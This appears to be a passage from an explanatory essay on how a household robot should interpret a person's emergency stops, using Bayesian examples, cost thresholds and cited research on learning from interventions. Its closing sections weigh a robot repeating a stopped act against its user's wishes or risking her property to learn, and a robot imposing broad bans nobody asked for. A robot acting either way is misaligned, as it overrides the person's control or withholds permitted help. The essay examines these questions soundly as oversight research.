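Avoidance can still be sensible, because collecting the evidence missing from the hot stove effect can do serious damage. If the person stopped the arm because the mug was about to tip over her only copy of a manuscript, the robot could try again to test whether she meant "never", but one failed test would destroy the manuscript. An unnecessary detour in the mug example adds 3 seconds. At five trips a day, that is about an hour and a half a year, and she can end the detours whenever she notices them.

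A broad ban also protects against the robot misunderstanding why it was stopped. If it avoids the laptop, the papers and the sharp turn, it doesn't need to identify which one prompted the stop. If it bans only one of them and guesses wrong, it may cause the accident the next time it carries a mug. Saunders and colleagues similarly accepted false alarms because they wanted to block every catastrophe.

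The argument is weaker when the robot has to give up something valuable, or when avoidance has dangers of its own. Going around the laptop takes a few extra seconds, but staying away from the desk means no coffee. A real spacecraft that always stayed away from the ground would eventually run out of fuel. If people stopped a household robot five times a day, it would receive more than 1,800 stops a year. If it treated each one as a broad, permanent ban, it would soon have very little left to do.

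Broad avoidance makes most sense for the few acts that could do serious and irreversible harm if repeated. Where to draw the line depends on how likely and how serious each mistake would be. The robot can't learn from the stop alone which acts are that dangerous, so it needs other sources, such as general knowledge about what coffee does to a keyboard. Saunders and colleagues suggest that overseers could also explain what made an action catastrophic. If a person adds "the laptop was open", the robot can narrow its ban without having to carry another full mug over the keyboard.

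## Telling the readings apart and acting before they are settled

A remark such as "the laptop was open" is useful because someone who objected to something else probably wouldn't have made it. Likewise, other evidence about a stop can separate two readings only if it is more likely under one than under the other. An invented version of the mug example shows how much this matters.

The arm swings the mug quickly over the open laptop while the person is typing, and she hits the stop button. She may object to any mug above an open laptop ("never"), to crossings while she is typing ("not now") or to the speed ("not this way"), or her elbow may have hit the button by accident ("unrelated"). The robot starts by giving each reading a 25% probability. It puts the chance of a stop here at 80% if she has any of the three objections and 10% if she has none.

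After the stop, the robot is 96% sure that she objected, but it can't tell which of the three possible objections she had, because each has a probability of 32%. A second stop in the same conditions would only raise each to 33%. But the robot's log also contains an earlier fast crossing that she didn't stop, when she was in the room but not typing.

| Reading | Belief after the stop | Chance of no stop on the earlier crossing | Belief after the log |
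|---|---|---|---|
| "Never" | 32% | 20% | 14% |
| "Not now" | 32% | 90% | 64% |
| "Not this way" | 32% | 20% | 14% |
| "Unrelated" | 4% | 90% | 8% |

One uneventful crossing has helped tell the readings apart, which no number of identical stops could do. "Never" and "not this way" are still tied because both predict a stop on every fast crossing. The robot needs a slow crossing to separate them. If the log also includes a slow crossing that she let pass while she wasn't typing, "never" drops to 4% and "not this way" rises to 16%. A robot that always crosses at the same speed, and only while she is typing, will never collect this kind of evidence.

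### When silence counts as approval

The log changed the robot's beliefs this much only because the robot assumed she was watching. If there was a 50% chance she had her back turned, the probability of "not now" rises only to 42%. If she was out of the house, the quiet crossing is no evidence of her wishes. In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, Bıyık likewise says that a robot can learn from the absence of a correction only if it knows the person had the chance to make one.

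*Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that also learns from the times a supervisor doesn't intervene. A person supervises a small self-driving car and takes over when its driving is no longer "good enough". The system labels the last 15 steps before a takeover as bad and everything before them as good enough, and it copies what the person does while in control. The "good enough" label is deliberately weak, so the car has to keep those actions on the right side of a threshold but doesn't have to treat them as the best available.

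Spencer and colleagues' one-tenth-scale car learned to take a right turn without crashing after 311 samples of human driving. A car that only imitated full demonstrations still couldn't do it after 1,680. A third method, which learned from the takeovers and ignored the times when the person didn't intervene, needed 223 samples, but its car weaved jerkily along the track because it was trained almost entirely on people's recoveries, which are jerky. Spencer and colleagues also prove that presses of an emergency-stop button, without any corrections, are enough in principle to train a policy that mostly stays within the good-enough region.

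These results depend on a supervisor who takes over as soon as the driving gets bad and never before. In simulation, a supervisor who hardly ever intervened taught the car almost nothing. Real people may also intervene too rarely or too late. Hedlund-Botti, Moorman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Learning Interpretable Features from Interventions*, had 13 people watch a four-legged robot attempt household chores and told them to interrupt its mistakes. Many waited until the failure was beyond repair, for instance until the robot had wiped all the plastic standing in for broken glass onto the floor. Some didn't seem to mind collisions.

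Silence may also become less informative over time. *Affective Computing for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2023) notes that people who train robots give more positive than negative feedback, sometimes ignore mistakes, and may give less feedback as the interaction goes on. Silence on the hundredth trip is therefore weaker evidence than silence on the first. In *Q-OIL*, the robot's actions were about equally good whether or not people intervened, so silence is better evidence about a stretch of behaviour than about any single action in it.

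People also keep quiet when little is at stake. In Korkmaz and Bıyık's example, a robot moves quickly towards a jar at the edge of a counter, and someone who would step in to save a glass jar might not bother for a plastic one. A robot therefore can't infer much about a full mug from a person's silence over an empty one. Their model of interventions subtracts the person's effort from what she stands to gain by stepping in. It also works outside simulation. A real arm trained with it learned to post an eight-sided block through the matching hole 80% of the time after four rounds of three supervised attempts. In a study with ten people, the model predicted interventions better than a neural network trained on the earlier rounds. But it takes into account only the current moment, so it can't represent someone who is waiting to see whether the robot will recover.

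The moments just before a stop need separate treatment, because a person may be losing patience while she is still silent. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) assumes that the person sees the robot's behaviour as getting steadily worse as the intervention approaches. It uses 876 corrections from 120 people supervising a robot arm that picked up and placed objects. Some models learned from the moments before each correction, and others from comparing the corrected motion with the motion it replaced.

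In early comparisons, the best run-up model predicted the time left until a correction with an average error of about 0.9 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for the corrected-motion model that was best at inferring goals. The corrected-motion model was better at working out where the person wanted the object to go, with an error of 0.07 compared with 0.16 for the run-up model, on a scale where zero is perfect. Models that combined the two kinds of evidence did well on both tasks, including with people whose corrections they had never seen. A bare stop comes with a run-up but no corrected motion, so it gives the robot the better evidence for predicting the next stop but less of what it needs to work out what the person wanted instead. Wang has not yet used the models to control a robot.

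### What the person says next

The most convenient extra evidence is often what the person says next. *Making Sense of Stop* recommends that a robot interrupted mid-task compare the new instruction with the old one and combine information from both if they seem related. Of the 12 interrupting stops that led to a repair, seven were followed by an instruction that reused part of the original, and five by a fresh start.

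In the kitchen, "bring it slowly" changes only how the robot should make the delivery, so it points to "not this way". "Wait until I've sent this" points to "not now". "Put the shopping away" is harder to interpret, because she may have remembered that there is ice cream in the shopping, or she may no longer want the robot to bring her coffee. In one of the stop recordings, a commander told the robot to go forward ten feet, said "stop" after nine, and then asked whether it could see any shovels. The researchers counted this as a repair, but they acknowledge that the commander may have gone back to an earlier question.

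People can also talk while they push. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, combine the two signals. In their example, a driver steers a semi-autonomous car away from some roadworks, which could mean that the driver wants to avoid the cones, to change lanes or to stay close to a puddle. "Stay far from the cones" leaves one explanation. A language model reads the sentence along with a description of the scene and of what the push changed. It then estimates which features the person is talking about, how far each weight should move, and how clearly the words say so. Each weight moves by

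(*v* × change from the push + shift from the words) / (*v*/*s* + 1).

Here *v* is the uncertainty of the words, and *s* controls how freely the weight may move. The system makes *s* large for features the person mentioned and very small for the rest.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a push reduces the time above the laptop by 0.3 and increases the distance from the table edge by 0.6. The person says "keep it away from my laptop", and the language model outputs a suggested shift of −2 in the laptop weight. With *s* = 1 and clear words (*v* = 0.1), the weight falls by about 1.85, nearly all of it because of the words. If she only says "careful!", with *v* = 9 and a suggested shift of −0.5, the weight falls by 0.32, close to the 0.3 from the push alone. The weight on the table edge, with *s* = 0.01, hardly changes in either case, although the push changed that feature more.

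Abi Nader and colleagues compared a robot using the full method with one that learned only from pushes and one that used the words only to choose which features to update. The errors below come from tests with simulated people and are zero when the learned weights have the right proportions.

| Task | Push only | Words choose the features | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm carrying an object past an obstacle | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
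| Car passing a cone and a puddle | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.08 |

For the arm, knowing which features the person meant made almost no difference. The improvement came from the language model's estimate of how much the weights should change. When 15 non-experts used a steering wheel to teach a simulated car, the full method had significantly lower error than either pushes or words alone. They found it easier to understand than the push-only method, though not significantly easier to use. One of them said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle by mistake, and the words kept the car from learning the wrong lesson. This is only one case, and nobody has yet measured how well the method works in general when words and steering contradict each other.

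The researchers found that recording and interpreting a sentence took roughly three to six seconds, which is fast enough for learning but much too slow to stop a moving mug.

Clear words can still leave the scope open. Someone who minds mugs only while she is typing might also say "keep it away from my laptop", and a robot with no feature for typing can't represent the difference. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) addresses this with FLEX, a system that uses language models to turn a correction into a change in the robot's list of features. FLEX can add a missing feature, broaden one that is too specific, or mask one that doesn't matter. "Not while I'm typing" could add a feature for typing, and "that goes for the tablet too" could broaden "laptop" to "electronics". The robot then learns from demonstrations how much weight to give each feature.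 Changing the features is probably more useful for telling "never" from "not now" than estimating a weight more accurately, because the two readings differ in the situations they cover.

### Asking, and labelling the buttons

If the person says nothing, the robot can ask, but some questions are much better than others. In the mug example, before the robot looks at its log, "Did you mean to stop me?" would get a yes 96% of the time and leave the three objections equally likely. "Was it because you were typing?" would get a yes 32% of the time, and a yes would settle the matter. After a no, "never" and "not this way" would each have a 47% probability, so a question about speed would settle nearly everything else. This assumes honest, accurate answers, and a busy person may say yes to any plausible guess to get back to her email.

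Bıyık describes robots that pause during a task and ask the person to choose between possible next actions. They decide when to pause and which actions to offer by calculating how much the answer is likely to improve their performance. The approach works mainly where the robot can present the alternatives in a way people easily understand, and it learns little from each answer. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* first selects the critical situations to ask about, then the format likely to give the robot the most information, taking into account that the person may not reply. By that standard, a robot shouldn't question someone who is in the middle of a sentence if it can wait until she gets up.

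The robot could also offer its own guess. Hedlund-Botti and colleagues plan a robot that says, in effect, "I think you interrupted because of the speed" and then tries again. They intend to compare it with a robot that doesn't infer a reason, one that lets the person pick the reason from a menu, and one that deliberately announces and acts on a wrong guess. The wrong guesses are a good control, since people may rate any robot more highly if it seems to be responding to them. The 2024 paper sets out the plan and the pilot, so it doesn't show whether the guesses help. The researchers also assume in their model that everyone who interrupts in the same situation does so for the same reason. That assumption fails in the mug example, where three people could press stop at the same moment for different reasons.

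Separate buttons would let the person label the signal when she gives it. After their pilot, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues decided to add a "warn" button that doesn't stop the robot, so that people can flag trouble before it is too late. A household robot might similarly have one button for "pause" and another for "don't do this again". Suppose someone who means "never" picks the second button 80% of the time, and anyone else picks it 10% of the time. One press of that button would then raise the probability that she means "never" from 32% to 79%. These error rates are invented, and the real ones could be much worse. People who enforce a standing rule by objecting to what is happening at that moment, as most did in the experiment with forbidden objects, might well press "pause".

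In an emergency, people will also hit whichever button is closest, so both buttons would have to halt the arm. It may be better to have one large stop button and collect the label afterwards. Even a correct label doesn't identify the behaviour, because "Don't do this again" could refer to the crossing, the speed or the coffee.

### Deciding whether to cross

The robot may have to make the next delivery before it has any of this evidence. Suppose it can either cross the laptop or take a detour that everyone would accept. If *p* is the chance that the crossing is unwanted, crossing has an expected cost of *p* × (cost of an unwanted crossing). The robot should cross only if this is less than the cost of the detour, or in other words if

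*p* < (cost of the detour) / (cost of an unwanted crossing).

The limit is 10% if an unwanted crossing is ten times as bad as a detour, and 33% if it is three times as bad. With the beliefs from the log, the robot would act as follows.

| Next crossing | Chance that it is unwanted | Cost ratio 1:10 | Cost ratio 1:3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, while she is typing | 92% | Detour | Detour |
| Slow, while she is typing | 78% | Detour | Detour |
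| Fast, nobody typing | 28% | Detour | Cross |
| Slow, nobody typing | 14% | Detour | Cross |

Without the log, the chance that a fast crossing is unwanted when nobody is typing would be 64%, and the robot should take the detour at either ratio. If there was only a 50% chance that she saw the earlier crossing, that figure falls to 53%, and the robot should again take the detour. So at a ratio of 1:3 the decision depends on whether she was looking up from her keyboard on one occasion, and the robot therefore has good reason to record where people were and what they were doing.

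However, treating every unwanted crossing as equally bad is too simple, because breaking a "never" is probably worse than going too fast. Suppose breaking a "never" is as bad as 30 detours and crossing too fast is as bad as three. A fast crossing with nobody typing then has an expected harm of 0.14 × 30 + 0.14 × 3, or nearly five detours. The robot should go round, although it still estimates a 72% chance that nobody would mind.

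If the person means "never" as a constraint, she hasn't agreed that avoiding a detour, however long, could justify a crossing. But the robot can't refuse every act that might be forbidden, because every act has some chance of being forbidden and it would end up doing nothing. It could instead refuse any act whose chance of being forbidden is above some small limit, such as 1%. Somebody still has to choose the limit, and it should be lower for a manuscript than for a tablecloth.

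The same penalties can be used to estimate when a question is worth asking. With a penalty of 1 for a detour and 3 for an unwanted crossing, making the fast crossing when nobody is typing has an expected penalty of 0.85. If the robot asks first and gets a true answer, it takes the detour only in the 28% of cases where it has to, for an average penalty of 0.28. The answer is worth the difference, 0.57 of a detour, or about 1.7 seconds if the detour takes three seconds. If the penalty for an unwanted crossing is 10 instead, the robot would take the detour without asking, and the answer is worth about 2.2 seconds. Few people would want to answer a question to save two seconds. But over a month with five such trips a day, the same answer could be worth more than four minutes, so it makes sense for the robot to ask once and remember the answer.

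### Restarting after an emergency stop

Under ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, resetting the button must not itself restart the machine. The reset only makes a restart possible, and someone then has to give a separate start command. The rule is the same whether someone pressed the button by accident or because a hand was caught in the machine, so the machine doesn't have to determine the reason.

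A kitchen robot's arm should likewise stay where it is after the person twists the stop button back out, until she tells it to go on. She may only be resetting the button after bumping it with her elbow, or checking that it still works.

The rule doesn't settle what the robot should do after the start command. She may have restarted it because she wants her coffee, not because she approves of the path it was on when she stopped it. If the robot counted every restart as approval, it would discard what it learned from nearly every stop, since people nearly always restart their robots eventually. It should treat the command as permission to move and use the cost threshold to choose the route. Since the mug is already near the laptop and the person is still typing, the robot should take the detour.

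### Trying again as disobedience

At a cost ratio of 1:3, the robot makes another fast crossing as soon as nobody is typing. The person could fairly complain that she has already stopped it. In her view, a robot that repeats a stopped act to find out what she meant is disobeying her and making her stop it again.

She is right about crossings in the original conditions. A fast crossing while she is typing is 92% likely to be unwanted, so it would probably annoy her, and the robot would learn almost nothing because another stop wouldn't help it tell the three objections apart.

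Whether the robot disobeys her by crossing when nobody is typing depends on what she meant by the stop. If she meant "not now", she didn't forbid this crossing, and a robot that refuses to make it is imposing its own rule. If she meant "never", crossing is what she forbade. The robot can't settle this by choosing the interpretation that suits it, and it is her laptop that is at risk.

A reasonable compromise is to have the robot weigh only the benefits and harms of the trip itself, not the value of what it might learn. It would then cross only when crossing is already the better choice for her. Learning systems often include that value because exploration helps them improve. Here, including it would mean the robot could risk her property, without asking her, to make later deliveries better.

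Under this rule, at a ratio of 1:10, the robot takes the detour every day, so it can't find out that the detour is unnecessary. It needs evidence it can get without repeating the act, such as old logs, the answer to a question, or a preview. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) uses previews during takeovers. While a person is in control, the robot's policy keeps predicting what it would do next, and a display shows the predictions, but the robot doesn't carry them out. If the person keeps control, the system treats the predictions as candidates for rejection. If she hands control back, the system leaves the predictions she accepted out of the rejected set.

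Before a kitchen robot leaves the counter, it could show the laptop's user that it plans to pass over the laptop, and wait for her to tap "yes". It shouldn't take silence as consent, since she may not be looking at the screen, but it could take a detour if she doesn't tap. Her "yes" would apply only to this crossing. To learn whether it may take the same route tomorrow, the robot would have to ask her if the route is always fine when she isn't typing.
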